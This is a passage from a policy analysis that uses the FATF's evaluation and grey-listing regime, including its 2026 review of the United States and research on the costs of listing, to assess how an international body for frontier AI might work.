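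The UN Security Council could go further, because the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. In September 2001 the Council ordered all states to criminalize terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets. In 2005 it strongly urged them to implement the FATF's standards. Resolution 2462 of March 2019 required states to make terrorist financing a crime even if nobody can link the money to a particular attack. The FATF regards this as the first time the Council wrote an existing FATF standard into international law. The resolution bound nearly every country to a rule that had begun as a small group's advice, without any parliament ratifying it.

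This record supports the first premise, but the leading state had a good deal of help. Jakobi doubts that others could do the same. The United States had run out of alternatives, and the rules proved useful for enforcing sanctions and tracing tax evasion, which gave members reasons to keep supporting them. Jakobi expects governments to be more suspicious of any similar network today.

### What a treaty would have changed

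The FATF's Mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. *The 40 Recommendations* (2004) describes the many countries that implement the recommendations as having made a political commitment.

According to Rodriguez Toribio's interviewees, UN delegates worked on a treaty against money laundering in the 1990s, but disagreements among states and rivalry among UN staff prevented it. The General Assembly did adopt a convention on terrorist financing in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it by September 11, 2001, and it did not enter into force until April 2002. The FATF issued its own rules on terrorist financing seven weeks after the September 11 attacks.

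The FATF's informality allows it to revise its standards quickly when its leading members care about the change, but it is not always quick. It published a report on virtual currencies in 2014 and amended its standards to cover them only in 2018. The Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in December 2022, but the FATF did not add the exemption to Recommendation 6 until June 2026.

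Ratification would have slowed the spread of the FATF's standards and given other states a real choice. A government that dislikes a treaty can stay out, or often join with reservations, and a state that stays out generally has no obligations under it. The FATF evaluates countries even if they had no say in its rules. That explains much of why the standards spread so far, and much of what Scherrer calls their legitimacy deficit.

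A treaty can also let states take disputes to a court. Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under the terrorist financing convention. In January 2024 the court held that Russia had failed to investigate alleged offenders, though it rejected most of Ukraine's other claims under the convention. A country that the FATF lists has no comparable court to appeal to.

Parliaments vote on the laws that carry out the Recommendations, but by then government officials have already agreed on the content abroad, and a refusal will count against the country in its next evaluation. National courts remain a check. Scherrer noted in 2006 that extending the reporting rules to lawyers faced a constitutional challenge in Canada, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the regime as it applied to lawyers. The FATF could lower Canada's ratings for the resulting gap but could not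 overrule the court.

The FATF itself has no founding treaty, but the law it spread came partly from one. One of its first recommendations, in 1990, was to ratify the UN's 1988 Vienna Convention, which already obliged its parties to make laundering drug money a crime.

### Whether AI has its own 40 Recommendations

The FATF could write its first standards within a year because it had American law, the Basel statement and the Vienna Convention to work from. Each recommendation also gave governments something to do, and there is no comparable list of recommendations for frontier AI.

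The closest thing to a common forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it reported eight points of agreement, which are set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from AISI, the British institute that coordinates the network. The members agreed that evaluators should follow practices that are good in any science and would be hard to object to, such as deciding in advance what they are testing for, describing their methods so that others can repeat them, giving uncertainty estimates and considering how a model performs in different languages.

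The network left five questions open:

- whether tests should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm
- what evaluators should test first when money and time are short
- which findings and methods they should keep secret
- how far reports should follow a fixed template
- how to test a whole AI system, including the tools around the model

By July, members had published papers on three of these questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing systems, Canada about disclosure and France about priorities. Each paper came from a single institute, so the network had still not settled the questions.

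That month it completed its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on tests in which software grades a model's answers. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so two institutes could follow it perfectly, agree on a model's virology score and still disagree about whether anyone should release the model. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents on long tasks, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps a person with a task more than an internet search would. A government worried about frontier AI would want most of this information. The network plans to look at agents next.

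The guidance is also for outside evaluators, and a country could endorse all of it without passing an AI law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the laws of a few American states are better sources for duties that a government might impose on developers. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

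| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶, with the main duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Developer publishes it |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Developer discloses how far it used any |
| Serious incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

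The EU code and California's law overlap considerably. Both call for developers to write down how they manage the worst risks, report on new models and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Both cover cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and the EU code adds harmful manipulation. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU code and California's law differ mainly on testing. As NAAIMES notes, the EU code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid inside and outside the test setting, whereas California mostly requires companies to disclose what they have chosen to do.

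More detailed standards are being developed. A group at NIST, the US standards agency, is writing "zero drafts" on AI testing, early texts that NIST will pass to private standards bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and which intends to turn existing standards into criteria that assessors can use. OpenAI calls outside checks of conformity a "critical missing trust layer," so one of the companies asking for international standards agrees that these checks do not exist yet.

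Who writes AI standards will affect how soon they are ready. A group of like-minded countries wrote the FATF's standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates that kind of group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rates the open process at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where revisions typically come every five years, low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. It places a group built around the United States and China in between on speed and legitimacy.

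AI standards are settled enough to evaluate states on a short list of laws. Assessors could check whether a country requires frontier developers to write a safety framework and report serious incidents, and whether a public office has the power and staff to follow up. They could not yet grade how safe a country's models are, because governments have not agreed on how to measure that or how much risk is too much. The FATF also began by checking mainly laws and institutions, and adopted its method for rating effectiveness only in 2013. However, money laundering was still recognizably the same crime in 2013 as in 1990, and an AI regime could not count on AI changing that slowly.

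Even the short list would be awkward for the United States, the proposed anchor. The American duties described here come from individual states, and OpenAI was still calling for a durable federal framework in 2026. An assessment of the country would therefore have to cover California and New York.

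## Mutual evaluation, and the 2026 evaluation of the United States

The argument's second premise is that evaluation and listing change what states do. The United States is a hard case for evaluation because it supplies much of the FATF's leverage, and no other state can use that leverage against it. The FATF published its latest evaluation of the country on December 1, 2026. The assessors thought well of most of the American system but gave it the lowest possible rating on company ownership, where the US government had abandoned its reform a year before they arrived.

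### From the choice of assessors to publication

An assessment team usually has five or six experts, mainly from FATF members, and FATF (2022) calls for at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. The FATF's president normally confirms the team at least seven months before the visit. Assessors must first pass a training course, and their selection takes account of whether they know the country's language and type of legal system. Reviewers from yet other countries check the draft for quality and consistency with earlier evaluations. The FATF evaluated the United States jointly with its regional bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean, which calls for assessors from those bodies too (FATF 2026).

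The country first sends the team its laws and regulations, and later its evidence that they work. FATF (2024) makes the country responsible for showing that it complies and that its system is effective. The submission also determines which version of the FATF's standards applies. For a report that goes to an October plenary, as the American one did, this is normally the version in force on July 1 of the previous year. If the FATF changes a standard after that date, the country is assessed against the change during follow-up.

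The on-site visit comes next, and in the United States it ran from March 9 to 27, 2026. Assessors have mostly finished reading a country's laws before the visit, so they spend it asking officials, banks and other businesses how those laws work in practice. A country that has a well-drafted law on seizing criminals' money but seizes almost none would get a good rating for technical compliance and a poor one for effectiveness.

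A country gets one of four ratings on each of the 40 Recommendations: compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Its rating on each of the 11 outcomes is high, substantial, moderate or low. A low rating means the country barely achieves the outcome, or does not achieve it at all, and needs fundamental improvements.

Countries dispute their ratings. The team writes two drafts, the country comments on them, and the two sides meet to settle what they can. Important disagreements that remain go to a working group and then to the plenary, where members adopt the report by consensus. A FATF member such as the United States can argue its own case there.

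Each report gets a final check for quality and consistency between adoption and publication. The plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, for example, and FATF scheduled them for publication in September or October. The plenary adopted the report on the United States in October.

### A shorter cycle and a deadline

Earlier rounds of evaluation lasted ten years on average. The round that began in 2024 should take six, according to FATF (2022). The order of evaluation depends on how long ago the FATF last evaluated each country, how much risk the country poses, and how large its economy and financial sector are.

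Countries now also receive a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions and have three years to carry them out. FATF (2022) warns that any country failing to do so will automatically face further measures, which may include public criticism.

Follow-up depends on a country's results. Countries with good results go into regular follow-up. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures* reserves the more intensive enhanced follow-up for countries that need major improvements. Countries that need fundamental improvements go to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which recommends to the plenary which countries to put on the grey and black lists.

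The FATF also rearranged two of the outcomes, which makes a country's old and new ratings harder to compare. Outcome 3 used to cover supervision, and outcome 4 the precautions that businesses take, for banks and other businesses together. Now outcome 3 covers both for the financial sector, and outcome 4 covers both for everyone else with duties under the standards, including lawyers, accountants, estate agents and casinos. Strong supervision of banks can therefore no longer make up for weak supervision of lawyers.

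### How this differs from inspecting a suspected cheat

In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. The government had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

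FATF assessors ask for documents, which the country may redact, and visit on agreed dates. They have no equivalent of the samples. If the country misses its deadlines, the FATF's president may write to the responsible minister, or the team may finish the report with the information it has. The country still has a reason to cooperate because it carries the burden of proof, and leaving a question unanswered is likely to hurt its rating.

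Mutual evaluation suits money laundering because the government under review is usually not laundering the money itself. The government may exaggerate how well its police are doing, but its laws are public and banks can contradict its claims. The method would work much less well if the government were hiding the violation. An evaluation could establish that a country has no law requiring AI developers to report incidents, but it would probably miss a training run that the developer and the government both wanted to keep secret.

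### The American ratings

In *FATF US evaluation 2026*, Charles Pycraft (2026), who writes about offshore finance, quotes the main findings of the FATF's report. The FATF found that the United States has "a mature and highly capable" system, with high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the 11 outcomes. It rated the country compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations and praised its financial intelligence, law enforcement, asset recovery, sanctions and core supervision of the financial sector.

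The other two outcomes were rated low. The supervision of businesses outside finance got this rating because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up trusts and companies still have no comprehensive duties against money laundering. The second outcome is transparency about a company's beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it, whoever's name is on the paperwork.

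The results look much like those of ten years earlier. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) also rated the country compliant or largely compliant on 30 Recommendations. The total had risen to 32 by March 2024, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), but it later fell back.

| | 2016 | March 2024 | 2026 |
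|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant | 30 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Recommendation 24, on who owns companies | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 8 of 11 | No new rating | 9 of 11 |
| Outcome 5, on transparency of ownership | Low | No new rating | Low |

The new low rating for businesses outside finance isn't good evidence that the country got worse. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States moderate on both of the outcomes it later rearranged. Even then, the assessors complained that lawyers, accountants and estate agents had few duties. A bill to cover many of them, the ENABLERS Act, passed the House of Representatives in 2022 but failed in the Senate. In this round, one outcome depends almost entirely on this gap, so its rating is low, while the stronger supervision of banks is rated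 separately and received a better rating.

Company ownership is different. The United States fixed much of that problem on paper and then undid the fix.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

For most of American history, anyone could set up a company in Delaware or Nevada without telling the state who owned it. The FATF objected to this in 2006 and again in 2016. Members of Congress had introduced bills on the subject since 2008, and the Corporate Transparency Act passed as part of a defense bill. President Trump vetoed the bill because of other provisions, but Congress overrode the veto and it became law on January 1, 2021.

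The act requires companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The act exempts 23 kinds of company, mostly those that are large or already regulated. Congress stated in the act that one of its purposes was to bring the United States into line with international standards against money laundering, which is about as direct a sign of the FATF's influence as a national law is likely to contain.

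FinCEN issued its rule in September 2022, and reporting began on January 1, 2024. The rule covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

The FATF published its upgrade that March, when older companies still had nine months to file. According to a note on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the new rating rested partly on the act and partly on a separate rule that makes banks ask corporate customers who owns them. The FATF upgraded only the rating for technical compliance and did not revisit the low rating for effectiveness.

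In 2024, the coming evaluation seemed to be working as a deadline for reform. The U.S. Treasury's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024) announced in October that the department was pursuing reforms ahead of the assessors' visit. FinCEN had also written new rules that year for investment advisers and for home sales without a mortgage.

In December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide, and over the following weeks courts suspended and revived the filing deadlines several times. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025. That month the Treasury, under a new administration, stopped enforcing the law against Americans, and FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Later that year FinCEN also postponed the rules on investment advisers and home sales.

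When the assessors arrived in March 2026, the register no longer covered American companies. Under the original rule, FinCEN had expected about 32 million companies to file at the start. The new rule would cover an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. An initial total and an annual count are not exactly comparable, but the gap is enormous either way. FinCEN does not check what these companies submit, and most state registries do not collect ownership information at all.

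FinCEN made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026, five months after the visit and two months before the plenary. Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies* that they also do not have to report the Americans who helped them register.

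FinCEN also plans to delete the information it had already collected about Americans. It needs permission from the National Archives to do so, and the Archives took public comments until November 30. Pycraft found no decision as of December 1. The FATF recorded the August rule and the planned deletion in a footnote because both came after the date to which its ratings apply.

### The Treasury's account and its critics'

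The Treasury announced the result on November 6, more than three weeks before outsiders could read the report. Its headline presented the evaluation as the FATF's recognition that the American system is effective. This is a fair description of most of the report, since the FATF rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial.

Other coverage led with the gaps. In *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, Appel (2026) told compliance officers that the country was falling short against money laundering and terrorist financing. This is harsher than the ratings on terrorist financing, because neither of the two outcomes rated low is about terrorism. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) is closer to the report, describing weaknesses in two areas of an otherwise capable system. Before the result, the FACT Coalition, which campaigns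 for financial transparency, had complained of the administration's "regulatory gutting" of the act in *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*.

FinCEN and the assessors disagree mainly about what could justify the exemption. FinCEN cited privacy, information security and public trust, and many commenters on its interim rule had asked it to delete their data. The FATF lets a country relax some duties where it can show that the risk is low. Privacy may be a good reason to limit an ownership register, but it has no bearing on whether criminals use American shell companies. The assessors concluded that the United States had not shown that the risk was low for American companies or American owners.

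The assessors found that American authorities can identify a company's owners in a complex investigation, but that they lack quick access to the information and a way to look for suspicious companies before an investigation starts. The FATF therefore asked for accurate and timely ownership information on domestic companies. It also asked the United States to "remove the exemption for reporting on US persons."

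### How far the United States was from the grey list

The FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, so the country has to report on its progress but is not on the grey list. Before the October plenary, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* had raised the question of whether the FATF would ever list it. On these ratings the question did not arise, because the FATF refers countries to the ICRG by numerical thresholds. A country that crosses any one of them goes under review. Two of the thresholds concern effectiveness:

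| Ratings that lead to a referral | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 6 outcomes rated low | 2 |
| At least 9 outcomes rated low or moderate, with at least 2 of them low | 2, both low |

The United States met neither threshold. It had the two low ratings that the second requires, but the assessors would have had to mark down seven more outcomes to moderate or worse.

There are also thresholds for technical compliance, based on the number of Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant. In the previous round, a country met the threshold if it had 20 such ratings across the 40 Recommendations, or three among the six core ones. The core ones cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. The United States had ten such ratings in 2026. In 2016, two of its low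 ratings were among the core six. The FATF chose enhanced follow-up over a referral in 2026, which implies that the United States also stayed below the current technical thresholds.

This left very little discretion over the referral. Members had discretion earlier, when they agreed on the ratings, because the difference between substantial and moderate is a matter of judgment. But a dispute over one or two ratings could not have changed the outcome. A member could also have nominated the United States for review over a specific risk, regardless of its ratings, but there is no public sign that any did.

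A referral would not have led automatically to listing either. The ICRG looks at what a country has done about its Key Recommended Actions in the 12 months after publication and then advises the plenary. The plenary's members, which would have included the United States, decide whether to list the country.

Fixed thresholds protect a small country with good enough ratings from being referred on a powerful member's whim. But they give the same weight to every outcome and every country. The United States has tens of millions of companies, and criminals from anywhere can use them. Its low rating on ownership still counts as only one of 11 outcomes, the same as for a country where few foreigners set up companies. A country can fail on that outcome in every round without coming close to the grey list.

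### Testing the sellers of shell companies

*Global Shell Games* (Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, 2014) tested whether firms that set up companies would do so without properly identifying the customer. Mutual evaluations do not collect this kind of evidence. FATF standards call for such firms to establish who the customer really is, normally from certified identity documents. The researchers posed as business consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, sending more than 7,400 emails in all. They asked for help with setting up a company and mentioned a wish for confidentiality, but did not buy the companies.

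They assigned the details of the emails at random, so differences in how firms replied to each version show the effect of the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption. In other versions, the consultant worked on government contracts in a very corrupt country, or had links to Islamic charities and a country associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

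Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Reminding firms of the rules did not increase compliance, and offering them extra money reduced it.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and so did firms in poorer countries. Among firms that specialize in setting up companies, as opposed to law firms, only Kenya's were easier to buy an untraceable company from than American ones.

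Tax havens had been under heavy pressure from the FATF and its members since the first black list in 2000, and many had begun to license and inspect these firms. The United States had faced no comparable pressure, and most of its states did not regulate the firms at all. The result therefore fits the premise that outside pressure changes conduct, but does not prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned the emails but not the pressure. Firms in a tax haven may instead be careful for commercial reasons, since a scandal could ruin a place that depends on selling companies to foreigners.

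The emails have other limits. Many firms never replied, and a firm that ignores a suspicious email may be careful or just busy. Some firms that didn't ask for a passport in their first reply might have asked before completing a sale. Still, these problems affect every group of countries, and they seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in favor of the tax havens.

The experiment took place before the Corporate Transparency Act. A working national register would have made careless firms matter less, because the company would have had to tell the government who owned it. Domestic companies are now exempt, so the police again depend largely on the ownership information that banks and other private firms happened to collect.

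### Accepting the review and ignoring the result

On one reading of this history, the United States submits to the same review as everyone else. It let foreign assessors question its officials for three weeks, and it sat in the plenary that adopted a report with two low ratings. The ratings do not suggest that the assessors were afraid of it. The reviews also had some effect at home. Reformers in Congress could point to two critical evaluations, and the law they passed names compliance with international standards as one of its purposes.

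The less flattering reading is that the United States can ignore the review's findings. The FATF had been asking for the same reform since 2006, and the country complied on paper for about 15 months, from January 2024 to March 2025. It dropped the reform after an evaluation had been scheduled and made the exemption permanent while the assessors' report was still in draft. As a result, it received a lower technical rating and a three-year roadmap. The toy model predicts this behavior from an anchor that nobody can exclude.

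Both readings fit the facts, because the United States has accepted being reviewed without accepting an obligation to act on the findings. Other states get an official account of what is wrong with American company law, which the Treasury cannot dismiss as the work of a hostile power after announcing the same report as good news. But they can't do much with that account, and a government that faces the grey list over its own failings has reason to call the arrangement unfair.

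On the second premise, the American case suggests that an evaluation with no real threat behind it can help people in a country who already want a reform, but cannot keep the reform in place once they lose power. An AI body anchored by the United States would have the same weakness. If Washington repealed a requirement that its AI labs report incidents, foreign assessors could report the repeal and put it on a roadmap, but could not make Washington reverse it.

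The roadmap on company ownership runs until late 2029, after the next U.S. presidential election. The next administration will have to decide whether to restore the register and again collect the millions of reports that FinCEN now plans to delete.

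## Listing as a sanction and what it does to listed countries

The United States could ignore its FATF evaluation because no other country could penalize it for doing so. Most governments are in a weaker position because the FATF can put their countries on a public list that the world's large banks read. These governments are the better test of whether evaluation and listing change what states do.

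### Getting on and off the lists

If the plenary isn't satisfied with what a country has done in the year after a bad evaluation, the government makes what the FATF calls a high-level political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and the country joins the grey list. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined 18 months after its evaluation was adopted in December 2024. In its *grey list* (2026) statement, the FATF credits the country with a new national strategy, guidance for banks and other businesses, and better use of financial intelligence, but it still listed the country, with nine tasks left to do.

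A country must complete its plan to get off the list. Once the plenary judges that the country has substantially completed it, assessors visit to check that the reforms are in use and that the government still supports them. Côte d'Ivoire made its commitment in October 2024, reached the visit stage in June 2026 and left the list on October 30, according to The Rio Times' *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List* (2026). It had improved its checks on who owns companies, among other reforms, and had sustained an increase in investigations and prosecutions.

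Other countries stay on the list for years. Haiti was added in 2021 and Cameroon in 2023, and all the deadlines in their plans have passed, but the FATF has so far only encouraged them to continue. Syria and Yemen had largely completed their plans by 2014, but war kept assessors from visiting, and both were still on the list in 2026.

A country can also move to the black list. Myanmar agreed to a plan in February 2020 and let it expire in September 2021. The FATF waited another year and black-listed the country in October 2022, with most of the plan still undone, according to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026). Iran has faced countermeasures since February 2020. Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns* reports that Iran still has not dealt with most of the plan it accepted in 2016.

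After the October 2026 plenary, the lists stood as follows:

| | Countries | What the FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | 18 | Take the FATF's findings into account when judging risk |
| Black list, extra checks | Myanmar | Make banks check customers and payments more closely, in proportion to the risk |
| Black list, countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial dealings with the country |

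The 18 jurisdictions on the FATF's grey list are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. None of them is a FATF member. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the list in October. The FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026).

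### Why banks do most of the punishing

Formally, the grey list is barely a sanction. The FATF says it does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries and that its standards do not provide for banks cutting off whole classes of customers. It also asks states not to disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances, the money that migrants send home.

Some governments have gone further in their own laws. Britain used to require extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), the automatic requirement has applied only to customers from black-listed countries since June 30, 2026, although firms must still make extra checks wherever they find a high risk. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's.

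In the United States, FinCEN's *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions* (2026) reminds banks that hold accounts for foreign banks of their duties, which include enhanced checks where necessary. FinCEN adds that banks should not use these duties to justify "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking," which means dropping whole groups of customers to avoid the risk that some are criminals.

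Banks often drop them anyway, in large part because of how dollar payments work. Suppose an importer in Nairobi owes dollars to a supplier in Vietnam. The importer's bank needs an account with a correspondent, a bank that makes payments on its behalf, and for dollars the chain of correspondents usually runs through New York. The New York bank may never have heard of the importer, but it can be liable under American law if the money is illicit. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle American charges over weak controls that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions.

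A correspondent bank weighs risks of this size against the fees it earns from one small foreign bank. If the account earns $50,000 a year (an invented figure) and a listing adds $60,000 in staff time, the correspondent loses money even if every payment is legitimate. It can raise its fees, ask for more documents or close the account. Closing the account costs the correspondent very little, but the Nairobi bank then has to find another way to access dollars, probably through an extra intermediary that charges a fee.

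The United States therefore supplies leverage without deciding on a penalty for each listed country. It makes banks liable for the money they handle, and the banks decide which countries are worth doing business with. The drawback is that nobody sets the size of the penalty. The FATF can ask banks to be a little more careful with Kenya, but it can't stop them from leaving.

The black list is weaker evidence of what listing does, because American sanctions already bar banks from holding correspondent accounts for Iranian or North Korean banks. The FATF's countermeasures therefore add little to Iran's isolation from the dollar.

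### The first black list, 2000 to 2006

The FATF began listing non-members before it had a proper procedure for doing so. In February 2000 it published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories," covering gaps in financial regulation, company laws that let owners stay hidden, refusal to help foreign investigators, and a lack of staff and money. Members reviewed 47 jurisdictions over two years and listed 23 of them, 15 in June 2000 and eight in 2001. The first 15 included the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia.

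Several governments that had gone a decade without adopting the FATF's rules changed their laws within months of being listed. Israel made money laundering a crime in August 2000. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama reformed enough to leave the list after a year. The Philippines had no money laundering law, so the FATF threatened it with countermeasures starting at the end of September 2001, and the president signed a law on September 29. The FATF imposed countermeasures on only three countries: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Ukraine amended its laws, and the FATF lifted the countermeasures against it within about two months.

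This is good evidence that the threat of being listed can lead countries to legislate quickly. It's less clear how much the FATF's list in particular contributed. In the same few weeks of 2000, the OECD published a list of 35 tax havens, and a forum of financial regulators graded offshore centers on the quality of their supervision. Caribbean governments that appeared on two or three of these lists had several reasons to legislate.

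The listed countries objected that they had never agreed to the FATF's rules. They also protested, with some justification, that the FATF's own members broke those rules. Austria, a founding member, still let customers open anonymous savings accounts in 2000 and agreed to abolish them only after the FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

The IMF also objected to the method. Its members included many of the listed countries, and its board wanted assessments to be voluntary, cooperative and uniform. In 2002 the FATF agreed to hold off on new rounds of listing, in return for help with evaluations from the IMF and the World Bank. It never resumed the old listing exercise, and Myanmar was the last country to leave that list, in October 2006.

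The FATF's current lists date from 2010. It now bases them on full mutual evaluations, and a grey-listed country knows what it has to do to get off the list.

### Whether listed countries change their laws

The main statistical evidence on the newer lists comes from the political scientist Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Morse argued that a public list lets banks and investors enforce compliance. When the FATF identifies a country as a poor complier, banks and investors move money elsewhere, and the government changes its laws to get the money back. Morse tested this with data on which countries had made terrorist financing a crime, and found that listing significantly increased the number of countries that had done so. The argument applies to countries that compete for foreign capital, since listing puts little financial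 pressure on a government that doesn't need it.

The argument also depends on banks trusting the list. If they believed that members listed a country for diplomatic reasons, they could learn nothing from the listing about the risk of doing business there. Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), examines how the FATF runs its reviews, a process that Lawfare's article on the book describes as technocratic.

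Selection is a problem for any study of whether listing leads countries to pass laws. The FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so listed countries have more laws left to pass. A country that made terrorist financing a crime in 2005 can't respond to pressure in 2012 by doing so again. The fair comparison is between listed and unlisted countries that all lacked the law. Even then, listing brings bad publicity along with a plan that names the missing law, regular meetings about it and often technical help. This makes it hard to separate the effect of fearing financial losses from the effect of having a detailed plan.

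This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to copy the whole FATF procedure, since the plan and the publicity would come together, but it would matter a great deal to someone hoping that a list alone would be enough.

### Whether listing costs money

The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold (2021). They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which economic variables to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was put on the grey list. The fall was spread fairly evenly over direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows, mostly loans and deposits.

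This would be a severe loss for almost any country, perhaps too severe to believe. The method can adjust for growth, debt or interest rates, but not for anything that nobody has measured. If a corruption scandal scares off investors in the same year that it damages a country's evaluation, the estimate will count the investment lost to the scandal as an effect of the listing.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses monthly records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. After a grey-listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent, while the number it sent did not change. The paper found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

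Monthly data make it easier to tell the effect of a listing apart from a slow decline. Payments were more likely to drop when the sender was in another country with weak money laundering controls. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, that banks in rich countries are being cautious. Perhaps banks in countries with weak controls worry most about their own correspondents, and avoid anything that could draw attention. Testing this would require data on individual banks.

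The most careful recent attempt is Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank. They also used machine learning to select controls, and added a second test for a sudden break in money flows when the FATF publishes its decision. A country's institutions don't get much worse overnight, so long-standing weakness can't easily explain a break at that date.

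Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and the second test found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, the first range is about $325 million to $650 million a quarter. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, probably because a bank that has closed an account has to pay to set up the relationship again.

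Relative to GDP, the IMF estimate is roughly three to six times as large, partly because the studies measure different things. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of publication, so they excluded anything banks had done during the evaluation, when banks could already anticipate the result. Their figures therefore understate the full cost of a bad evaluation. A break at the publication date could still have other causes, such as a political crisis in the same month, though that is unlikely to happen in country after country.

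Other researchers have found that listing has little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui review several of their studies. Kudrle (2009) followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found little systematic effect on their share of world finance. Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims in annual data for 126 countries. Farias and de Almeida (2014) found negligible reactions in stock markets and exchange rates. The review also cites Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) on how far the results depend on which countries and listings a study includes.

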